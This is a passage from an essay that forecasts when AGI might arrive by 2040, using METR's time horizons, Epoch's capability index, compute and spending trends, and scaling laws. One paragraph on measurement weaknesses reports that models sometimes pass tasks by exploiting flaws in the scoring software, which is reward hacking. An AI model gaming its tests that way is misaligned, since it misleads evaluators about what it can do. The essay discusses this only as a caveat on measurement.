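A computer then finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. The models don't need to have taken the same tests, as long as the tests overlap. Suppose an older model scores 90% on an easy test and 5% on a hard one, while a newer model scores 99% and 40%. The hard test distinguishes them much better than the easy one, and when models start to score near the maximum on it, a harder test can be used to compare them. The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150,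 and no score corresponds to AGI.

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024, at about 15 points a year instead of about 8. The speedup began a few months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which it trained with much more reinforcement learning. The timing is consistent with this training having caused the speedup, but doesn't establish that it did. The pace has been fairly steady since then. The top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

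The ECI also gives a rough check on METR's doubling times. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The recent pace of 15 points a year therefore implies a doubling every four months, and the earlier pace of 8 points a year implies one every seven and a half months. These roughly match the two speeds in METR's data, and the change comes in about the same year. The rule comes from the models METR tested, which weakens this evidence, but the agreement still makes it less likely that METR's choice of tasks produced the whole speed-up.

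It is less clear whether progress has sped up a second time. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's in-house version of the index, which includes unreleased models, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, on public models alone, someone could argue that there was one step up at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Even that step may be small. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cites a graph of Naam's in which Mythos is close to the ECI trend.

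### How long until a working year

To see what these trends imply for 2040, take a working year of 2,000 hours as the target and ask for 80% reliability. The starting point is the 3 hours 6 minutes of Mythos Preview in March 2026. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(2,000 / 3.1) ≈ 9.3

At four months per doubling, this takes about 37 months, until April 2029. At seven months, it takes about 65 months, until August 2031. There are 177 months between March 2026 and the end of 2040, so this would still happen in time if the doubling time slowed to an average of about 19 months.

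The newer, second-hand figure gives earlier dates at the lower success rate. Going from 40 hours to 2,000 takes 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months at the reported pace of 3.6 months per doubling.

A gradual slowdown delays the forecast date more than a fixed slower pace might suggest. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 20% longer than the one before. The horizon then reaches a working year in about September 2033. If each doubling takes 30% longer, the date is early 2038, and if each takes 40% longer, it falls after 2040. So a forecaster who expects the working-year horizon to arrive after 2040 has to expect progress to slow a great deal, and should be able to explain why. Slower growth in compute is the obvious possible cause, because the past trend depended on developers spending more on compute every year.

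### Why a working-year horizon isn't AGI

METR warns that its horizons don't measure which jobs AI can do. The people it times have never seen the code, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. Naam says METR estimated this gap to be as much as tenfold. With a tenfold gap, a model with a 2,000-hour horizon could do what an experienced employee does in about 200 hours, or five weeks of work.

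The tasks are also mostly about software. METR looked at other fields and found similar exponential growth but very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A field that lags behind software but grows at the same rate stays a fixed number of doublings behind, about ten if its horizon is a thousandth as long.

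| Target, at 80% success | Doublings from March 2026 | Date at 4 months each | Date at 7 months each | Slowest average pace that meets 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours on METR's tasks | 9.3 | April 2029 | August 2031 | 19 months |
| The same, if METR's times are ten times too long | 12.7 | June 2030 | August 2033 | 14 months |
| 2,000 hours in a field with a horizon 1,000 times shorter | 19.3 | August 2032 | June 2037 | 9 months |

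Even the last row meets the deadline at either measured pace, but it leaves little room for a slowdown. It also assumes that the lagging field improves at the same rate as software. That may not hold, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so developers can improve coding and maths faster than work whose quality is a matter of opinion.

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and few of them penalize a single mistake. None involves working with other people or agents. METR's original paper acknowledges this limitation, and Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, considers it serious enough to make the benchmark nearly worthless as a guide to automation. Lee (2026) observes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that in a real workplace it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and colleagues can disagree about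 whether someone did it well.

I think Witkin goes too far, because a measure can be inaccurate about the level of ability and still show how fast it is rising. But the difference in level is large. Naam puts the 80% horizon on real research work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. However, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports that its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October.

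AGI could also arrive before the horizon reaches a working year. The 2,000-hour mark is a convenient place to stop the calculation, but the definition of AGI doesn't require it. Most cognitive jobs consist of work that takes hours, days or weeks, with other people setting direction in between. An AI system that did week-long pieces of work reliably and cheaply in every field could do more than half of paid cognitive work without managing a year-long project alone.

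### Where the measurements are weakest

The estimates are least certain for the newest models, which matter most for the trend. METR's January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other lengths were estimates. With so few hard tasks, there was little evidence of where Opus 4.6 would start to fail, so the top of the model's interval is above 60 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

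The flat curves make this worse. On the curve for Opus 4.6, a change of ten percentage points in the success rate near the middle moves the 50% horizon by a factor of two. If the horizon doubles every four months, that equals four months of progress.

Decisions about cheating can easily cause a change of that size. Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring software, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and several people then decide which to re-score. Counting a hacked run as a success exaggerates what the model can do, but counting it as a failure may understate it, because the model might have been able to do the task properly. If newer models cheat more often, how hacked runs are scored affects the slope of the trend as well as its level.

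Errors in the human times matter in a similar way. If every task takes an expert half as long as METR recorded, all the horizons halve and the doubling time stays the same. If the recorded times are more inflated for long tasks than for short ones, perhaps because a newcomer loses more time in a large codebase, METR overstates the growth. Leaving out failed human attempts could instead make the recorded times too short, since the people who gave up might have taken the longest. Witkin also objects that the sample of people was very small and drawn from the researchers' peers.

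Marcus's more basic objection, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, is that human time is a strange measure of difficulty for a machine. The GPT-5 results partly support him. The model always succeeded on a third of two-hour tasks and always failed on another third, which wouldn't happen if only length mattered. Length predicts success well enough on average to produce a smooth trend for this mix of tasks, but a different set of tasks with the same lengths could give a different horizon.

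He also complains that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and for most jobs it plainly is. Opus 4.6's time horizon at 80% success is about 3.4 doublings shorter than at 50%, a lag of a little over a year at the four-month pace. METR expects still higher success rates to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. That is a guess, and it matters for any job where a 1% failure rate is too high.

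These extrapolations will be harder to check as tasks get longer. To time one person on a task that takes a working year, METR would have to pay them for a year. If the models' time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold in that time.

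## Projecting the supply of compute

Most of the capability trends above come from a period when developers made their largest training runs about five times bigger every year. How much further those trends can go depends partly on how long developers can sustain that growth.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any training run with a published estimate. There seems to be no public estimate for GPT-6 Astra or the other closed models of 2026. Epoch has little data on closed models since early 2025, according to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Any projection therefore starts from a figure that is more than a year old.

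### Where the growth comes from

As in the earlier example of effective compute, growth in training compute is growth in spending multiplied by growth in compute per dollar.

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put the growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year and the growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49 times a year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold yearly growth in training compute, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch measures directly for leading language models since 2020.

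Costs have risen partly because training runs have become longer, which ties up the chips for more time. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown by 1.4 times a year. Dividing the annual growth in cost, 3.5 times, by 1.4 gives growth of 2.5 times a year in the value of the chips in use at any one time.

Run length will probably stop growing first. Runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of money, because better chips and methods arrive before they finish, and on current trends the leading developers will reach that limit around 2027. If nothing else changed, the growth of training compute would then slow from about 5 times a year to about 3.7. Chip performance per dollar is the steadiest factor. Genewein and colleagues report that compute per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year for six decades. Spending has contributed the most to growth and could also change the fastest.

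Compute can also be calculated from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × top speed of each × share of that speed achieved × time

Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 72 days. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at full speed the run would have reached 10²⁶ FLOP. It used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 40% of that.

The largest known data centre in late 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, has as much computing power as 1.5 million H100s. Running for 100 days at the same 40% utilization, it could do about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times as much as Grok 4's training run. If training compute grows fourfold a year from Grok 4, it will reach 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 and 8 × 10²⁷ in 2027, so this one site could keep a developer on that path for most of the next year. The computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according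 to Epoch AI.

### Four limits on growth to 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) was the first full account of what might stop this growth. The largest training runs then used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and six more years of growing fourfold a year would bring them to about 2 × 10²⁹. Epoch estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow by 2030, and concluded that 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was feasible.

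| Limit | Largest run it allows by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

**Power.** Llama 3.1's chips needed up to 1,700 watts each, including cooling and other equipment, or 27 megawatts in total. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

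Epoch projected that US data centre capacity would grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030, with 60 going to uses other than AI. The best-supplied company might get a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and use 80% of that, or 8 gigawatts, for one training run. That is only just enough, and Epoch thought power was the limit most likely to be reached first.

The slowest steps in making AI chips were producing high-bandwidth memory and packaging it with the processor. Epoch expected chip output to grow 30% to 100% a year. Its central projection was that developers could have the equivalent of 100 million H100s for training by 2030, not counting chips used to serve customers.

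**Data.** Epoch estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models read) after removing duplicates. The largest known training sets at the time had about 15 trillion. The estimate is very uncertain. Existing collections of web pages hold about 100 trillion tokens, while Epoch's high-end figure for the indexed web, taken from Villalobos et al. (2024), is two quadrillion.

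To turn tokens into compute, Epoch used a common rule for efficient training, which calls for about 20 tokens per parameter. Each token costs about six operations per parameter, so

training compute ≈ 6 × (tokens / 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

With 500 trillion tokens, this gives about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 800 trillion tokens, more than Epoch's central estimate for the whole indexed web. Images and video might add another 400 trillion tokens, although nobody knows how much they help a model reason.

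Developers can also generate training data with AI. Like reinforcement learning, this works best where answers are easy to check, because the developer can generate many attempts and keep the good ones. Epoch estimated that producing a full training set this way would take about as much compute as the training itself, doubling the total. If compute grows fourfold a year, that would set growth back by six months, a small delay for removing the limit on data.

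It is uncertain whether this does remove the limit. Models trained too heavily on AI output can get worse, and extra compute stops improving the data if the checks are unreliable. Genewein and colleagues are fairly optimistic that models can instead learn from their own interactions with simulations and the real world.

**Latency.** A network learns from one batch of data before it starts the next, and each of its layers takes a minimum time to process a batch. Larger networks have more layers and need more batches. Beyond some size, a developer couldn't finish training in nine months however many chips it had. That size was far above any training run Epoch expected by 2030, but the limit matters for forecasts to 2040.

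### What has changed by late 2026

So far, supply is ahead of the 2024 projections. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, roughly 13 million of them that year. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continues, the world total will pass 130 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027. Growth was faster in 2023, at about six times a year. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between generations of chips.

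Power capacity has also grown quickly. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 two years later, and it has forecast at least 10 in 2027. That would be more than the 8 gigawatts that Epoch, in its central estimate, expected the best-supplied developer to have for a single training run in 2030, but a company never puts all its capacity into one run. Anthropic used at most 27% of its compute to serve customers in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), but the rest had to cover experiments and staff use as well as training.

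Funding has been easier to find than Epoch could assume in 2024, when its best evidence of ambition was a plan for a $100 billion data centre. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion, but only because suppliers delivered capacity late.

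There are other signs of shortage. The price of renting a given amount of compute normally falls by about 30% a year. But *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that by July 2026, renting an H100, a chip from 2022, cost 50% more than the previous December. Anthropic ran short of compute and bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at well above the prices it usually pays, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that memory now makes up 63% of the component cost of an AI chip, up from 52% in early 2024.

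Connecting to the electricity grid is slow too. In 2024, new US power plants waited an average of five years for a connection, and new transmission lines took about ten years. In June 2026, the federal energy regulator told six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users such as data centres (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, 2026).

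These shortages make compute more expensive, but they show that customers want more of it than suppliers can deliver. They haven't yet pushed growth below the path Epoch thought feasible.

### Why growth will probably slow around 2030

The leading developers' compute has been growing faster than the supply of chips because they have been taking a larger share of it, which they can't do indefinitely. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. At those rates, a 20% share becomes 80% within five years. If the world's stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales now do, the same rise takes about three years.

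After that, the leading developers' compute can grow only as fast as total chip production. With chips improving by 1.49 times a year, fourfold annual growth in compute requires spending to grow by about 2.7 times a year. Epoch suggests AI capital spending might be $1 trillion in 2027. If the leaders could no longer increase their share of chip production after that year, fourfold growth would require $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7.2 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, which is well over a tenth of current annual world output.

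Others expect a slowdown at about the same time. A comment in *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* argues that pre-training compute will keep growing fairly quickly until 2029–2031 and then grow not much faster than chips improve.

Revenue would have to grow along with spending. Wiblin estimates that $600 billion of AI investment in 2026 needs about $600 billion of revenue a year to pay off, because the chips have a limited lifespan. At the same ratio, $19 trillion of spending in 2030 would need about $19 trillion of yearly revenue, nearly a third of the roughly $60 trillion that workers worldwide earn each year. AI could hardly earn that much unless it was already doing a large share of the world's work. So spending could keep growing at the current pace past 2030 if AGI had nearly arrived by then, but a forecaster can't assume that growth in order to argue that AGI will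 arrive.

Finance may not be the main obstacle in the short term. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part, which the chip supplier Broadcom had partly guaranteed, and wanted 8.5% on a riskier part that lacked the guarantee.

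But the sums have since become much larger. By November 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). It would have to rise by about half to match the cost of those deals. Revenue grew 45% from the second quarter to the third, after more than doubling from the first to the second.

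Investors have become nervous as well. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that the four big technology companies lost $900 billion of market value after releasing their third-quarter results, and that three of them had spent more cash than they took in. The companies don't seem to be cutting back yet. Alphabet, Google's parent, said its capital spending would rise significantly in 2027, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026).

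### A projection to 2040

If the largest training run grows fourfold every year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, it will be 1,024 times larger in 2030, at about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is above Epoch's central estimate for 2030, because Grok 4 was already ahead of the trend that Epoch projected in 2024. If 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is the ceiling for 2030, growth until then is 3.3 times a year, and the 2040 figures below must be divided by 2.5.

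A rough cost estimate for the 2030 run helps show which growth rates are plausible afterwards. Epoch's 2024 calculation implies that 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take the equivalent of about 50 million H100s. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build, and if it holds 1.5 million H100-equivalents, as Colossus 2 does, each H100-equivalent costs about $25,000. Four years of chip improvement would cut that to about $5,000, so the cluster would cost about $260 billion.

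| Growth after 2030 | Orders of magnitude added by 2040 | Largest run in 2040 (FLOP) | Yearly growth in spending | Cost of the cluster in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times a year | 1.8 | 3 × 10³¹ | About zero | $0.3 trillion |
| 2 times a year | 3.0 | 5 × 10³² | 34% | $5 trillion |
| 3 times a year | 4.8 | 3 × 10³⁴ | 101% | $285 trillion |

The last row is out of reach for an economy like today's, because the cluster would cost more than twice what the world now produces in a year. Reaching it would require AI to transform the economy first, or chips to improve much faster than they have. The middle row is possible if AI becomes one of the world's largest industries and a few developers dominate it. The first row only requires spending to hold steady and chips to keep improving at the recent rate. Even this row isn't guaranteed, because if chips improved by only 1.3 times a year, steady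 spending would add just 1.1 orders of magnitude.

Data and latency limits also make the rows with faster growth less likely. By the rule above, a run of 5 × 10³² FLOP would need about 42 quadrillion tokens, twice the top of Epoch's range for 2030, and would exceed the latency limit. New network designs could raise that limit. Reinforcement learning also needs less human text, and much of its compute is used for attempts that can run in parallel. Still, growth of 1.5 to 2 times a year seems a reasonable central assumption for the 2030s.

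On any of these paths, compute grows much faster before 2030 than after it. The largest training run grows a thousandfold from 2025 to 2030, but the next thousandfold increase takes at least ten years if growth is no faster than twofold a year. If AGI depends on more compute, it is more likely to arrive in any one year around 2030 than in any one year in the late 2030s.

### Shocks to supply

This projection assumes that nothing interrupts chip production or investment. The most obvious threat is a blockade of Taiwan or a war over it, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI chips. Existing chips would keep working, and Wiblin notes that many are still in full use after six to eight years. But growth would largely stop until other factories could replace the lost output. A two-year halt while compute was growing fourfold a year would leave the largest training run 16 times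 smaller than projected. In the 2030s, with compute doubling each year, the same halt would leave it only four times smaller.

A fall in investment could have a similar effect even if no factories were lost. Suppose spending on the largest training run in 2028 is half of what the trend implies, then stays flat while chips improve by 1.5 times a year. The largest run in 2030 would use about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, one-fourteenth of the projection. Ten more years at the same rate would bring it to about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP in 2040, only four times the original projection for 2030. Halving the budget accounts for a factor of two in the 2030 shortfall, and the two missing years of spending growth account for the remaining factor of seven.

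## Estimating what more compute buys

The delay to AGI that a shortfall like that would cause depends on how much worse models are when their developers have less compute. Developers use compute for pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference, and the benefit of adding more differs among the three. Researchers have measured the benefit best for pre-training.

### The pre-training formula

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. For each token in the text, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, and researchers average this over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. At 25%, the loss would be 1.39.

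Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls along a smooth curve as a model's size, data and compute grow, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. They advised developers to put most of any extra compute into a bigger model and relatively little into more data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that size and data should instead grow in equal proportion. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, used about the same compute as Gopher and had a quarter as many parameters, but it performed better because it had trained on more than four times as much text.

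They also fitted a formula to their results:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Its estimated value is 1.69. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, with A at about 406 and α at 0.34. The third is the penalty for training on only D tokens, with B at about 411 and β at 0.28. The last two terms add up to the reducible error, the only part of the loss that more compute can remove.

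For Chinchilla, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so ten times the compute is enough to train about 3.2 times as many parameters on 3.2 times as many tokens. That shrinks the second term to 68% of its size and the third to 72%. The reducible error, which is the sum of these two terms, falls by about 30%, from 0.25 to about 0.17, but the total loss falls only from 1.94 to 1.86.

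The reducible error is proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.15. Each tenfold increase in compute leaves about 70% of that error, so two increases leave about half and three leave 35%. In the investment slump described above, the training run with one-fourteenth of the projected compute would have about 1.5 times as much reducible error as the projected run.

The exact constants are less certain than they look. For *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the data from one of Hoffmann's plots and found that the published formula fitted it poorly and that the published error margins were far too narrow for the number of models in the study. Their fit puts E at 1.82 and implies that a tenfold increase in compute leaves about 66% of the reducible error, compared with 70% under the published formula. This difference is minor for a forecaster, and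 the corrected formula agrees better with the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla.

### From lower loss to new abilities

The formula predicts loss, which is an imperfect guide to the abilities a forecaster wants to know about. A model's abilities can improve a lot while its loss barely changes, because loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are unimportant. Suppose that one token in a thousand decides whether a proof works, and a better model raises its chance of getting that token right from 10% to 90%. Its loss on that token falls by 2.2, but its average loss falls by only 0.002, which is too small to notice on a graph.

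A smooth improvement in accuracy per step can also produce a sudden improvement on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step task about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 90% of the time. For a hundred-step task, the same improvement raises the success rate from almost zero to about 37%.

Someone who knew the exact loss of next year's model would still have to guess what it could do. Forecasters usually extrapolate from what past models could do at each level of loss, which gives little warning of an ability that no earlier model had.

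### Reinforcement learning and its ceilings

The evidence on reinforcement learning is newer and thinner. For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). They measured how often models solved maths problems held back from training, and found that the results followed an S-shaped curve:

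pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (m / C)^s)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, m is the amount that gives half of the possible gain, and s is the steepness of the curve. If a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, and s is 1, it reaches 40% when C equals m. It reaches 56.4% with ten times as much compute and 59.6% with a hundred times as much, so the last tenfold increase adds only 3.2 percentage points.

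The ceilings moved when Khatri and colleagues changed the setup, which weakens the evidence that reinforcement learning eventually stops helping. Using more precise arithmetic in one part of the calculation raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer answers slowed its early progress but also raised the ceiling. A larger model had a much higher ceiling than the main eight-billion-parameter model and overtook it with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Many other design choices changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling but hardly moved the ceiling.

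A fitted ceiling therefore applies only to one model, one training method and one set of problems. Pre-training and reinforcement learning also seem to work best together, because a better pre-trained model gives reinforcement learning more room to improve it. The experiments covered tasks that a computer can check, mostly maths, and did not measure how far the gains carry over to other work.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, is more pessimistic about how much compute further gains will take. He used OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, which plot scores on AIME, a maths competition for American high school students. Using about 100 times more compute at inference raised the score from around 20% to around 80%, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from around 33% to around 66%. Ord treats the second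 slope as half the first, so matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times more compute for reinforcement learning.

That number depends heavily on how one reads the chart. The rounded scores give a ratio of 60 points to 33, which implies a factor of about 4,000. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis. The chart also has few data points. Ord found roughly consistent results for later OpenAI models. But Epoch also cites smaller experiments in which a newer training method had more than twice the slope of an older one, and OpenAI had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was a small part of its costs.

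Ord's other argument is stronger. Reinforcement learning improved quickly partly because developers had spent so little on it. If it takes 1% of a training budget, a developer can increase its share fiftyfold, to half the budget, but only once. After that, spending on it can grow only as fast as the whole budget.

### Longer reasoning

A model that writes more before it answers can refer back to its earlier steps, detect mistakes and try another approach. This is why o1's AIME score rises so much when it has more time.

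A developer can also run a model several times and keep the best attempt. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, ten attempts have an 89% chance of at least one success. This only helps if there is a way to recognise the right answer, and it doesn't help with tasks the model always fails. In METR's tests, for example, GPT-5 never succeeded on a third of the two-hour tasks.

Epoch AI largely agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning helps by teaching models to make good use of longer answers. This matters for the cost limit in the definition of AGI because a developer pays for training once, but users pay for inference on every task.

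### Whether AI work is getting more expensive

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord estimates what AI agents cost per hour of human work. For a model that succeeds at two-hour tasks half the time, he divides the cost of one attempt at such a task by two hours. His data come from a METR chart of how each model's time horizon grows as spending increases.

On that chart, a human software engineer costs about $120 an hour. Each AI model has a point where its hourly cost is lowest, after which returns diminish. That lowest cost ranges from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3. The models cost far more near the limits of their ability.

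| Model | Length of task | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | At its cheapest point | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Where its performance levels off | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 |

o3 fails half its attempts at its longest tasks. If a failed attempt is worthless, each success costs the equivalent of $700 an hour, nearly six times the human rate. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord concluded that some of METR's trend came from spending that couldn't continue, and that practical use of AI would fall further behind the headline numbers. He called this moderate evidence, because the chart covered few models and the prices for OpenAI's reasoning models were estimates that might be several times too high.

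Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, later analysed METR's data and reached a very different result. Wiblin reports that Redwood found the cost of completing a task with AI stayed at about 3% of the cost of having a person do it, even as the tasks became longer. Models now write hundreds or thousands of times more reasoning than they did several years ago, but mostly because people give them bigger tasks, which would also take a person longer. In January 2026, Wiblin had suggested that more than half of 2025's gains might have come from using more inference on the same questions. He withdrew much of that claim after seeing Redwood's analysis.

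Both findings could be right about different tasks. A two-hour task was at the edge of GPT-5's ability, so it cost about as much as paying an engineer to do it. The same task is well within the ability of a later model with a 12-hour horizon, and probably costs much less. As models improve, the tasks that are expensive for them get longer, while the typical successful task can stay cheap. Redwood's result is better evidence on whether AI is becoming uneconomic in general, though it is one analysis of one set of mostly software tasks.

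With AI at 3% of the cost of a person, a developer could also improve results by spending more on inference for each task, up to about 30 times more before the costs were equal. Wiblin notes that the gain would be one-off, after which progress would return to its previous pace, and that it might be small because both people and AI get less out of extra thinking time after a while.

If the first system to do a job is too expensive, it may not stay that way for long. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the cost of a given ability falls five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, for example, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold a year.

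At that pace, a system that costs ten times as much as a person would cost the same in 12 to 17 months. The cost limit would then change the answer for 2040 only if the first capable system appeared in about the last year and a half before the deadline. Prices could fall more slowly for difficult work. Some of the decline comes from training small models to imitate large ones, and Epoch warns that these small models tend to be more brittle and may do better on benchmarks than in practice.

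### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the case for a wall

The claim that scaling had stopped working was most persuasive in 2025. That February, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. It did worse on competition maths than o3-mini, a cheaper reasoning model, and OpenAI withdrew it from its API within months. Epoch AI then estimated, in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, that OpenAI had trained GPT-5, its next flagship model, with less compute than GPT-4.5.

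Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) made the pessimistic case carefully. It argued that GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a much better pre-trained model, which suggested that OpenAI saw weaker returns from pre-training than from reinforcement learning. Several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had not produced very large jumps. The author cut the probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%.

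The evidence didn't show that larger models had stopped improving. GPT-4.5 had more pre-training than o3-mini but lacked its training in long reasoning, so comparing them shows mainly that reasoning matters a lot for maths. OpenAI had limited compute in 2025, and reinforcement learning then improved its models more than pre-training did for the same compute, which can happen even when pre-training still works. A commenter on Redwood's post also suggested that OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run. Epoch AI found dramatic improvements both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the benchmarks that people cared about at the time.

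Redwood's post also forecast that METR's time horizon would double about every 170 days for roughly the next two years. Starting from GPT-5's 3.6 hours in August 2025, that rate gives about 18 hours by September 2026. The reported figure for GPT-6 Astra is about 40 hours.

### What the Mythos jump suggests

On Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude's score had risen steadily for two years before Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos then gained about six months' worth of progress in three months. According to Wiblin, a likely explanation is that Anthropic trained a much larger model from scratch. He repeats a rumour that it had about five times as many parameters as the previous Opus models, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed the size.

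The rumoured size would be enough to matter. Under the Chinchilla formula, giving a well-balanced model five times as many parameters and the same data would reduce its reducible error to about 80% of the original level. If the data also grew fivefold, training would take 25 times the compute and leave about 60%. For comparison, an ordinary tenfold increase in compute leaves about 70%. The formula can't be used to convert these percentages into months of progress.

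Anthropic kept improving Mythos over the next two months, and its progress seemed to return to the old pace. That fits a one-off gain from a bigger model better than a lasting acceleration. But the evidence is thin, because it depends on two measurements two months apart. Anthropic also later reported a faster rise since October 2025, which is evidence for a lasting acceleration. If that faster pace was real and lasting, things other than a bigger model must have contributed.

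If Wiblin is right about the cause, progress will come partly in steps, because developers train a new largest model only every year or two. A trend line that starts just before one of these steps and ends just after it will make progress look faster than it is. Measuring from one new pre-trained model to the next is safer.

### OpenAI's perplexity series

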